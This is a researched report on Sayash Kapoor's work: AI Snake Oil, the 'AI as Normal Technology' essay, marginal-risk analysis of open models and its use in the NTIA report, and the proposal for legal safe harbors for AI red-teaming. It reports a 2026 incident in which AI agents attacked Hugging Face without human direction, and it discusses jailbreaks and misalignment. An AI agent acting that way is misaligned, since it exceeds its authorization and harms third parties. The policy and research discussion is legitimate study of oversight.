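# Sayash Kapoor's influence on AI policy and on how AI is evaluated

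## Who Kapoor is and how "AI snake oil" and "normal technology" spread

Sayash Kapoor is a computer scientist at Princeton University who studies how to test AI systems and what governments should do about them. He and his doctoral adviser, Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan, wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) and the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), and people now use both titles as phrases in their own right. His other policy work covers the marginal risk of openly released models, legal protection for outside researchers who test AI, and tests that measure the cost of AI agents as well as their accuracy.

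A few terms recur in that work. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. An open model is one whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as browsing the web or running code, to finish a task.

"Influence" can mean attention, documented use or effect. Attention includes press coverage, prizes and invitations. Documented use means that a government body, a company or a research group adopts an idea and cites the work it came from. Effect means that a decision would have gone differently without the work. Kapoor has received plenty of attention, which is easy to count, but effect is hard to show for anyone. Nearly all of his work is co-authored, sometimes with twenty or more people, so he shares the credit with his co-authors on each piece.

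### Career and recognition

Kapoor finished a computer science degree at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur in 2019 and joined Facebook in London as a software engineer. In his October 2025 CV, Kapoor (2025) describes the job as building machine-learning models to combat Covid-19 misinformation and non-consensual intimate imagery. He left in December 2020 and began his doctorate at Princeton the next month. He writes on his homepage that he will join the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant professor in fall 2027. In November 2026, he, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani, a frequent co-author, announced a non-profit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL).

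The honor journalists know best is Kapoor's place on TIME's first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, published in September 2023, in an entry he shared with Narayanan. Rouse (2023), announcing the news for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, described the people on the list as leading the conversations about AI, which fairly describes the attention they receive. Kapoor also lists a best paper award at the FAccT conference on algorithmic fairness (2019) and an impact award at the CSCW conference (2022), for papers with four and five authors respectively. He later received a Rockefeller graduate prize fellowship at Princeton (2024–25), a $130,000 Mozilla fellowship (January 2025), and a Siebel scholarship and the Jacobus Fellowship (both September 2025). The Jacobus is the highest honor Princeton's graduate school gives an enrolled doctoral student. Nature named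 *AI Snake Oil* one of its ten best books of 2024.

### From a talk to a book

The phrase "AI snake oil" comes from Narayanan and predates the collaboration with Kapoor. Narayanan used it in a talk first given at MIT in November 2019 (Hulette 2021, *How to Recognize AI Snake Oil*). In the slides, also titled *How to recognize AI snake oil*, Narayanan wrote that much of what companies sell as AI "does not and cannot work". The opening example was a company that claimed its hiring software could assess a candidate's personality and suitability from a 30-second video, using body language and speech patterns and ignoring what the candidate said. Narayanan called the product "an elaborate random number generator".

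Narayanan has since said that this was a suspicion in 2019. In a later talk, which The Singju Post transcribed, he described an investigative journalist's test of such a system. The journalist uploaded copies of the same video, one with a bookshelf digitally added in the background, and got radically different scores.

Narayanan was more careful in the rest of the 2019 talk than in its title. He sorted AI applications by what limits their accuracy. He said perception tasks such as face recognition and speech-to-text were improving fast because there is a right answer to learn. Systems that automate judgment, such as spam filters and hate speech detectors, would always make some errors because reasonable people disagree about the right call. He called predicting social outcomes, such as who will reoffend or do well in a job, "fundamentally dubious". His main evidence was a contest in which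 hundreds of researchers tried to predict how children and their families would fare. They had 13,000 features per family, but the best models hardly beat a linear regression with four variables. He also cited COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses 137 features to predict reoffending. It was about 65% accurate, while a simple formula using only age and number of prior offenses was about 67% accurate.

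Narayanan put the slides online on November 19, 2019. In *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book*, Narayanan and Kapoor report tens of thousands of downloads, two million views of the accompanying tweets, and 40 to 50 invitations within two days to turn the talk into an article or a book. Narayanan held off because he thought he did not yet know enough to fill a book.

Kapoor became involved a year later, in fall 2020, when he took a Princeton course on the limits to prediction taught by Narayanan and the sociologist Matt Salganik. He was still at Facebook then, according to the dates in his CV. The class found strong limits to forecasting in nearly every field it looked at. The exception was civil war, where a series of recent papers reported that AI far outperformed older statistical methods. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in every one of these papers that claimed an advantage for AI. Once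 they corrected the errors, the AI methods did no better than twenty-year-old methods. Kapoor had already seen at Facebook how easily engineers make such mistakes and how late they notice them.

The two launched the *AI Snake Oil* newsletter in 2022. It had 13,000 readers by September 2023 and more than 65,000 subscribers by October 2025. Princeton University Press published the book in 2024. *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, by the writer Audrey Watters (2026), quotes the definition from the book's introduction: "AI snake oil is AI that does not and cannot work as advertised." The words "as advertised" make this definition broader than the 2019 formula, since it can include a working product with exaggerated marketing. Narayanan had defined the term more narrowly in an interview with Matsakis (2023), *The Princeton researchers calling out 'AI snake oil'*, as AI that does not work at all, and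 said most of it is predictive AI such as hiring tools. Murray's *How to spot real value in AI* reports a talk on the book with the same emphasis, using tools for hiring, lending and criminal justice as examples. People who use the title to dismiss chatbots are applying it to something Kapoor and Narayanan mostly did not mean.

They did sometimes underrate generative AI, though. In the 2023 interview, Narayanan also said that scaling (making models larger) had "already basically stopped yielding dividends" and called the case for urgent action on existential risk a "tower of fallacies". The remark about scaling now looks wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference three years later, Narayanan (2026) described AI capabilities in software engineering and AI research as "advancing very rapidly".

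### "AI as Normal Technology"

The phrase "normal technology" dates from April 2025, when the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay of about 15,000 words. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term is compatible with enormous change. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species with a will of its own.

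They use "normal technology" to make three claims about AI. They describe present-day AI as a tool. They predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, with economic and social effects that unfold over decades. They also argue that people can and should stay in control of it, which they say requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

1. Capability is not adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products built on them), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use one) and diffusion (use spreading through society). Each has its own speed. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests memorized knowledge, so the score reveals little about whether the model can practice law.
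2. Adoption is slow, above all where errors are costly. The authors had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, and most still ran on decades-old statistics. They also cite a sepsis predictor from the medical software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal tests and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Outside safety-critical work, habits and organizations are the brake. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it.
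3. Capability is not power either. Power, in the authors' sense, is the ability to change one's environment, and people decide how much of it to hand to a system. They can limit it with audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and restricted access, much as they do with other hazardous machinery and software.
4. So there is time for ordinary policy. The authors want governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to cope with developments nobody foresaw. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful models in few hands, because it concentrates power and creates new points of failure.

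The second step has the most evidence, though most of it is historical. The essay's best contemporary evidence is an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but the use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The survey captured one moment in a fast-moving market. The safety argument depends more on the third step, which requires organizations to keep the controls in place. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from the analysis, and they present their account as a median outcome, without probabilities.

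"AI as Normal Technology" makes two testable predictions. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interest.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to correct misreadings of their essay. They called the essay the most influential thing either had done and renamed their newsletter after it. The new name marked a change of subject, from what AI was doing at present to its effects over the medium term. They also announced a second book, planned for 2027.

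The main misreading was of the word "normal", which many people took to mean "mundane" or "predictable". The authors replied that powerful technologies typically have social effects nobody predicts, citing AI companions and "AI psychosis", which had surprised most observers. They conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it would not have signaled their opposition to treating AI as an exception. They also told some new supporters that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 that summer did not support their thesis, which concerns what happens after a capability exists.

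Their restatement reduced the idea to the causal claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many points at which to shape them. They candidly called this "a very weak claim" and said that many readers find it almost tautological. In the April essay, they had promised predictions that would reveal whether AI was behaving like normal technology. By September, they said the core of the thesis was the causal framework, not "any of the specific impacts", which makes it much harder for events to count against the thesis.

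### Where the phrase went

The essay quickly drew attention. On the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* in April 2025, Narayanan argued that "power is not just a property of the AI system itself" but also of the environment people put it in, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025). In May, Kapoor joined a panel on the essay at RAND, the policy research organization, and gave a talk on it at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The Economist published a piece in September headlined "What if artificial intelligence is just a 'normal' technology?"

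The essay owed some of its prominence to an opposing paper, *AI 2027*, which also came out in April 2025. That paper, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, presents a scenario in which AI overtakes people at virtually every task within about two years. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes a debate built around the two papers and notes that the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein used them this way.

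The two groups were less happy to be treated as opposites. In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine Asterisk with three of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, including Kokotajlo. In the article, both sides expect continuous progress, but the *AI 2027* side thinks it will speed up sharply once AI automates AI research, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect gradual, year-on-year improvement like that of earlier technologies.

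Klein returned to the subject on October 9, 2026, when he interviewed Narayanan for *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. The program notes describe the essay as "extremely influential". The episode's title comes close to summarizing the essay's third step.

All of this shows that serious people paid attention, including some at institutions that advise governments. The World Bank hosts a set of slides on the essay (Narayanan, *AI as Normal Technology*), which suggests that somebody there wanted to hear the argument, but not that the Bank adopted it. Not all official language has moved toward "normal". According to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, President Trump proposed calling frontier AI "super intelligence" at the United Nations in September 2026 and told the assembled leaders that whoever wins it "wins".

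### Objections, and how the thesis has shifted

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, replied at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group disputes six of the essay's positions, including slow diffusion, speed limits on AI progress, and the idea that control can make up for AI whose goals aren't aligned with human intentions. On diffusion, it reads Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that safety worries will hold users back, perhaps for decades. But they also argue that organizations take time to change, which would slow diffusion even if nobody were worried.

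They have a stronger case on "speculative risk", the essay's term for a danger that further research might show to be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor classed catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended, as speculative and gave it low priority. That became harder to defend in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any person directing them to. The first reports favored the view of AI as normal technology. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, wrote that the agents had reached four accounts and that researchers thought the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. A month later OpenAI let outside researchers look at its information, and Newton (2026) concluded that *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

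The attack was not catastrophic, and better ordinary security might have prevented it, as one would expect from the essay. But OpenAI responded by changing its own research infrastructure, testing and monitoring, which suggests that the problem started inside the lab. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI's risks arise mainly in deployment, and had treated the speed of development as largely irrelevant. An attack that begins before deployment is a problem for that claim, even if it does little damage.

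Another criticism concerns capability itself. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything better than people. If it will, no jobs will be left, including the job of managing other AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that when automation makes a task cheap, human work moves elsewhere, increasingly to specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. This assumes people will still have something to add. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that people no longer do in chess, where a player with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it, but they expect few real jobs to resemble chess. That is a prediction about future capability, and how slowly factories adopted electric motors has little bearing on it.

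In June 2025, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* raised a milder objection, calling AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. The September 2025 guide largely accommodated this objection, since its authors already thought the social effects of technology were unpredictable.

Watters criticizes the term from the opposite direction. After months of hacks, outages and market shocks, she finds it strange to call any part of AI normal. Her deeper complaint is that placing AI in a long line of ordinary technologies repeats an old story in which progress has one direction and the public's part is to get used to it. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers' pose of neutrality shields their work from political scrutiny. She also asks what changed between calling AI snake oil and calling it normal, since in her opinion it still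 does not work as advertised.

Watters allows that her reading may be ungenerous, and in one respect it is, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject technological determinism and the point of their causal chain is that people can intervene along it. "Snake oil" and "normal" can also both be right, since the 2024 book was aimed chiefly at predictive tools and the essay at advanced AI in general. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's most recent statement gives her some support. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), a November essay announcing STABL, criticizes people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. It cites resistance to self-driving cars as one example and describes making a goal of the status quo as an obstacle to "technology-enabled societal progress", a position that leaves little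 room for refusing a technology outright.

The same essay also shows a change in the thesis on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In the July 2026 keynote Narayanan defended it as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He added that he was not losing sleep over it and did not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This is still a real concession, on exactly the point where *AI 2027* had placed the disagreement.

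By November the exception had become a research program. Kapoor and colleagues plot responses to AI on two axes: how seriously they take its transformative potential, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and outcome. AI executives who expect a century of progress in a few years score high on the first and low on the second. The authors observe that the same is true of some of the AI industry's strongest critics, who look for safety mainly in slowing the growth of capabilities. Defenders of existing institutions have the opposite scores. STABL scores high on both. On new medicines, for instance, its founders accept that clinical trials may hold up anything AI discovers, and then ask how testing could go faster.

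The first item on STABL's agenda is how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. Its founders expect capabilities to keep rising quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. The group plans to repeat the test regularly as models improve.

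## Marginal risk and the US report on open models

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor opposed policies that concentrate control of powerful AI models. Since 2023, Kapoor had been working on a narrower question underlying that dispute: how much danger does a developer add by letting anyone download a model's weights? The developer cannot take back copies that people already have, and it loses most of its ability to see or limit what they do with the model.

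*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed estimating the marginal risk of open models, defined as how much they raise society's risk from intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. For instance, an open language model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen adds little marginal risk if Wikipedia has the same description.

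Marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. The 25 authors allow the baseline to be a world without open models, a release in which users reach the model only through the developer's servers, or some hypothetical alternative. They leave out scenarios in which AI takes over and admit that the method cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### The six steps, applied to hacking

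The authors adapted their method from threat modeling, a standard practice in computer security. They applied it to two cases, one of which was the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst describes the misuse, who might attempt it and with what resources. In this case the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Attackers start with an advantage, since they need only one flaw and defenders have to deal with all of them. They also have tools already. Programs called fuzzers find flaws by feeding software unexpected inputs, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins, can help automate the search.
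3. Establish the existing defenses. Defenders can run the same tools and patch what they find. They layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, and some pay outsiders to report bugs.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The authors knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but nobody could tell whether they ran on open models. Closed models were not clearly safer, because attackers and defenders make the same request when they ask a model to find flaws in code. When the authors showed ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 a piece of code with a known flaw, both spotted it.
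5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk. Language models help defenders too, for example by letting a popular fuzzer test more of a program. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

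They concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk was low. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about more capable models. After the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, an analyst repeating the exercise could not take that assumption for granted.

By contrast, the paper found considerable marginal risk in its other worked example, fake sexual images of real people. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open image models let non-experts make them, and users can adapt those models to depict a particular person. The paper cites real incidents with clear harm. It judged good defenses hard to find, since many of the models run on a phone or a laptop, but considered it feasible to crack down on specially adapted models and on the distribution of the images. The framework therefore does not always favor openness, and it can direct policy toward something other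 than the original model.

### What earlier studies lacked

Kapoor and colleagues then graded seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse commonly associated with open models. They found six incomplete. Four offered no evidence of marginal risk, and two offered some.

| Misuse studied | Evidence of marginal risk | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (personalized scam emails) | None | How open models would get past protections in email services and operating systems |
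| Malware | None | Any incident involving open models, or a comparison with closed models and web search |
| Disinformation | None | Whether the content works, and what it costs to distribute |
| Bioweapons | None | A comparison with information already online |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Direct comparison with closed models and other technology |
| Non-consensual sexual images | Partial | Comparison with closed models and tools such as Photoshop |
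| Child sexual abuse images | Full | None |

The spear-phishing study shows what "incomplete" means here. Its author clearly identified the threat of low-skilled criminals using a language model to write scam emails. He gave examples of successful scams but did not estimate how much harm such scams already do. He mentioned some defenses without analyzing how well they work, and he did not state his assumptions, such as that those defenses would fail. A model that writes a thousand convincing emails adds less risk if spam filters catch them as well as they catch emails written by people.

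The grading has limits. The authors picked one study per threat and did not require it to have compared open models with anything else, so some researchers received low marks on a question they had not set out to answer. The voice-cloning study dates from 2019, before most of today's open models existed. The malware study also covers a different threat from the authors' own hacking case, and they acknowledge that malware needs a separate analysis, so their low estimate for flaw-finding does not rebut that study. They describe the incomplete studies as insufficient evidence of added risk, but those studies' findings may still be correct.

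### The route to Washington

The concept of marginal risk reached policymakers before the paper did. Kapoor and his co-authors had discussed the work at workshops, including one that Princeton and Stanford held jointly in 2023. That December, Bommasani, Kapoor and eight others published a policy brief through Stanford, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, and they later published on the same subject in *Science* (2024). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, identifies the advice to think in terms of marginal risk as a key takeaway of the brief.

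In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the report, and Kapoor sat on the panel that launched its consultation in December.

NTIA issued its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on February 20, 2024, a week before the date on Kapoor and Bommasani's paper. NTIA didn't use the term "marginal risk" in the request, but it asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and with those of other software and information resources. It also cited the December brief twice, once on how openness helps outside experts scrutinize models and once on degrees of openness. NTIA therefore knew of the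 brief, but it is impossible to tell whether it got the comparison from there, since regulators routinely compare new technologies with existing alternatives.

Bommasani, Kapoor and others submitted a comment in March urging NTIA to consider marginal risk. NTIA received 332 responses, and one endnote of its final report quotes seventeen that use the concept. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, wanted open models compared with closed models, the internet and smaller models that would be much harder to control. New America's Open Technology Institute asked the agency to replace "vague discussions" of risk with a precise account of what open models add. Microsoft, Meta and the US Chamber of Commerce also argued from marginal risk.

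Among the quoted passages by other groups, only the one from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security names Kapoor. But the agreement was not entirely independent of him, because his paper had co-authors at CDT, GitHub and Meta, which all filed comments. Meta releases open models, so it had a commercial reason to favor a test that puts the burden on those who want restrictions.

### What NTIA adopted

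NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk. Its July 2024 report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models. And it must come from future releases, beyond what people can already do with public weights.

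NTIA also applied these tests to benefits, which goes beyond the paper. Kapoor and his co-authors had conceded that their framework offers no way to weigh benefits against risks. NTIA did not find one either, and wrote that models were changing too fast for it to say whether the benefits or the risks were larger.

NTIA found that there was "not sufficient evidence on the marginal risks" to conclude that restrictions were currently appropriate, "nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future." It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now while collecting evidence, comparing it with preset thresholds, and keeping the power to act. Restrictions would become an option if marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits.

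NTIA was most definite about the marginal risk from fake sexual images, including images of children. It found that open models had increased this risk over both closed models and older technology. But most of the models responsible were smaller than those the agency had been told to examine. Biden's order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people had used to make such images, has 860 million.

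NTIA cites *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* in at least thirteen endnotes. Five support points about competition and research, such as the claim that academics need open models for some kinds of work. Three concern sexual imagery and two concern hacking. Two cover the concept of marginal risk, including a quotation of the paper's definition, and one supports doubts that more disinformation would overwhelm online platforms. The agency also cites the December brief and two pieces by Kapoor and Narayanan, one on disinformation and one on how OpenAI's policies affect research.

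A federal agency quoted the definition of marginal risk and organized its analysis around the idea, which is unusually clear evidence of use. Whether this changed the agency's advice is harder to establish. NTIA's conclusion about the evidence resembles the one Kapoor and his co-authors had drawn from existing research five months earlier, and their paper gave the agency a respectable way to state it. But NTIA also said it was following longstanding US policy in favor of wide access to digital technology, and most of the comments it quoted on the point supported the same approach. It might well have advised against restrictions anyway. President Trump revoked the order behind the report in January 2025.

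### Objections

Small increases can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack succeeds 10% of the time before any open model can help with it. Five developers then release one model each, in turn. Each model is slightly better than the last and raises the success rate by 2 percentage points. Every release looks minor compared with the model before it, but after the fifth, the attack succeeds 20% of the time, double the original rate.

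The paper partly answers this objection. Its baseline is the existing risk without open models, so all 10 points count. The objection applies more strongly to NTIA's comparison with weights that are already public. The agency had a practical reason for that comparison, since nobody can recall the first four models and blocking the fifth would prevent only 2 points of the increase. A careful assessment would report both the 2 points, for a decision about the fifth model, and the 10 points, for judging a policy that allows all five.

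A baseline set by closed models can also shift. If closed models double an attack's success rate to 20% and open models then match them, the marginal risk of the open models over the closed ones is zero. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another one, but this warning does not change that result.

Another objection is that a government can later reverse a mistaken decision to hold back a model, but a developer cannot undo a mistaken release. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and list the inability to withdraw a model among the distinctive properties of open release. They reply that irreversibility applies to every open model, so it cannot show which misuses are serious or where to stop them. The reply is fair, but it doesn't address how much more evidence one should want before taking an irreversible step. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge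 that they do not offer a complete method for deciding on releases.

NTIA tried to deal with irreversibility by anticipating what open models would be able to do. Closed models usually gain a capability first, so the government can test them and prepare before open models catch up. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway", and commenters in 2024 estimated that it lasted between six months and about a year and a half. That could be enough time for an agency that is already monitoring closed models, but NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

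A study that fails to show added risk does not prove that open models are safe, particularly if nobody has looked hard. Kapoor and his co-authors agree, and they call for more research with funding that does not depend on AI developers. But they want policymakers to consider further intervention once researchers have reduced the uncertainty and shown a significant marginal risk. In practice, this favors openness while the question is unsettled. NTIA's wording is more neutral, but its advice had the same result, and the agency acknowledged that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might arrive only after a dangerous model had been released.

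### Attackers and open models in 2026

Some of that evidence has begun to appear. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected that in the near term AI would mainly help attackers who were already capable, though it thought this might change as better models spread. In November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models.

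This is much stronger evidence than Kapoor and his coauthors had in February 2024, when they knew of no successful use of open models to find software flaws automatically, but it does not establish marginal risk. An investigator would first have to separate the attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, and then estimate how many of the attackers using open models would otherwise have bought access. OpenAI's comment to NTIA shows why this comparison matters. The company said it had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its closed models, and that it could not have done so had it released the weights. NTIA drew a different conclusion from the episode, that attackers may use closed models even when open ones are available.

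The investigator would also need to measure cost and scale. The British agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. Many organizations do not follow good practice, and an old kind of attack can do far more damage if it becomes cheap enough to try on everyone. If open models account for most of the fall in cost, their marginal risk could be large even though they have not made new kinds of attack possible.

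## Legal protection for outside researchers who test AI

Anyone can test an open model on their own computer without asking permission, but to test a closed model, a researcher needs an account with the company that runs it and must accept rules that usually forbid the test. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers for good-faith testing or block their access. (Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its flaws.) Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, led the paper's 23 authors, and Kapoor and Stanford's Kevin Klyman were joint second authors.

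### How testing breaks the rules

A company's usage policy prohibits people from using its models to produce certain content, such as hate speech. To test whether a model will produce it, a researcher has to ask for it, which breaks the policy. The terms of service then allow the company to close the researcher's account, often without explanation or appeal, or to go to court.

The authors knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, but one case is public. Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper, had reported with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, without a refund. Midjourney's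 terms now included a warning to anyone whose copyright infringement cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

The authors also talked informally with colleagues about how such risks affect research. Some people chose less sensitive subjects, such as testing text when images would have been more revealing. Others shared their findings only with close contacts. Much of the research was on Meta's Llama 2, because researchers could download it and had no account to lose. The authors admit that these conversations left out everyone who had given up or never started, so although they can show that companies suspended researchers, they can't show how much research was never done.

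Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization or beyond what it authorized. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking.

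### Two separate promises

Software companies faced a similar conflict with outside hackers, and many settled it by publishing rules. The hacker must test only the listed systems, do no damage, report any flaw promptly and keep it confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. In return, the company promises not to sue. GitHub, for example, promises not to take civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its policy. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

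By early 2024 several AI companies had safe harbors too, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into other people's accounts. The protections left out much of what AI researchers look for, including misinformation, abusive images and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). Anthropic and Meta also kept "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith.

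The paper's legal safe harbor would extend the security promise to every kind of flaw. A company would treat research that follows its disclosure rules as authorized, bring no section 1201 claim over it, and waive any terms of service that conflict with it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The promise covers only civil suits, so a researcher who gets an image model to produce illegal pictures could still be prosecuted. The authors want governments to address that risk.

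The technical safe harbor protects access. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, even when the findings might hurt its interests, and would restore any that it had wrongly closed. The authors suggest two ways to run this:

- A university or nonprofit could vet researchers in advance, give them access through its own account keys and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar part in research on Meta's social media data.
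- Researchers could register their plans with the company and appeal if it suspended them, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a deadline of, say, 30 days.

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot handles questions about suicide worse in Zulu than in English. She registers a plan to ask 2,000 questions. After 900, the company's software flags her account and the company closes it.

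If the company offers only the legal safe harbor, the researcher can report the flaws she has found and later publish them without fear that it will sue her. But without an account she can't ask the remaining 1,100 questions, and her comparison may be worthless. If it offers only the technical safe harbor, she appeals, the reviewer sees that the flagged questions match her plan, and she finishes the study, but the company could still sue her when she publishes. She needs both protections, and she would lose both if she posted a working jailbreak online without first telling the company.

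### Who decides what counts as good faith

Bad actors could claim to be researchers, so the authors propose that good faith be judged after the fact, by what the person did, and not by the company alone. A fraudster who used a jailbreak to write scam emails could not show that he had followed the disclosure rules, so the company could still sue him.

That works well for lawsuits, because a court can look back at the whole episode. It works less well for accounts, because a company has to decide whether to keep serving someone before it knows what they will do with the results. Under the proposal in the paper's appendix, the company would therefore also consider who the person is. It would check whether the account belonged to someone at a recognized research institution, whether the flagged requests fit the registered plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. It could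 suspend anyone who had not registered, and contact the supervisor of anyone it still doubted.

These checks would stop most impostors, but they would have done little to help Southen, who appears on the paper without an institution. Elsewhere the authors favor protection based on how people behave rather than who they are, but they partly compromise on that principle in their sketch of the technical safe harbor to make the scheme workable. They acknowledge that the objections deserve a fuller reply and that nobody has yet measured the trade-off between more testing and more misuse.

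### The campaign in Washington and New Jersey

The authors released the paper on March 5, 2024, together with an open letter to AI companies. The letter asked for a legal safe harbor and for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access, as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reported that more than 350 people signed it in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a June memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization. They also pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research.

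On copyright, the campaign joined an existing effort. The Library of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 every three years, and in June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one covering research on bias in generative AI. Longpre spoke at a hearing on the petition in April 2024. In August, he and Klyman met Copyright Office staff alongside the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group. According to the council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), they wanted the exemption to cover research into trustworthiness generally, beyond security and safety.

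The Library refused in October 2024, on the advice of Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office. Her reasons appear in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). She found that researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption from copyright law would not change. She also thought that the usual methods of testing AI probably did not violate section 1201 in the first place:

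- Logging in with a valid password does not break a lock, even if the terms of service forbid what the user does next.
- A researcher who slows down to stay within a service's limit on requests is complying with it.
- A jailbreak prompt goes through a model's safeguards in the same way as any other prompt, as far as the evidence showed.

The safe harbor paper partly worked against the petition. Perlmutter quoted its statement that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions" to show that legal protection would not solve the problem. She also noted that the paper gave no specific example of research that section 1201 had stopped. Account suspensions had also limited another study in the record. The researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main jailbreaking experiment because repeated attempts led to account suspension, but they did not mention any fear of a lawsuit.

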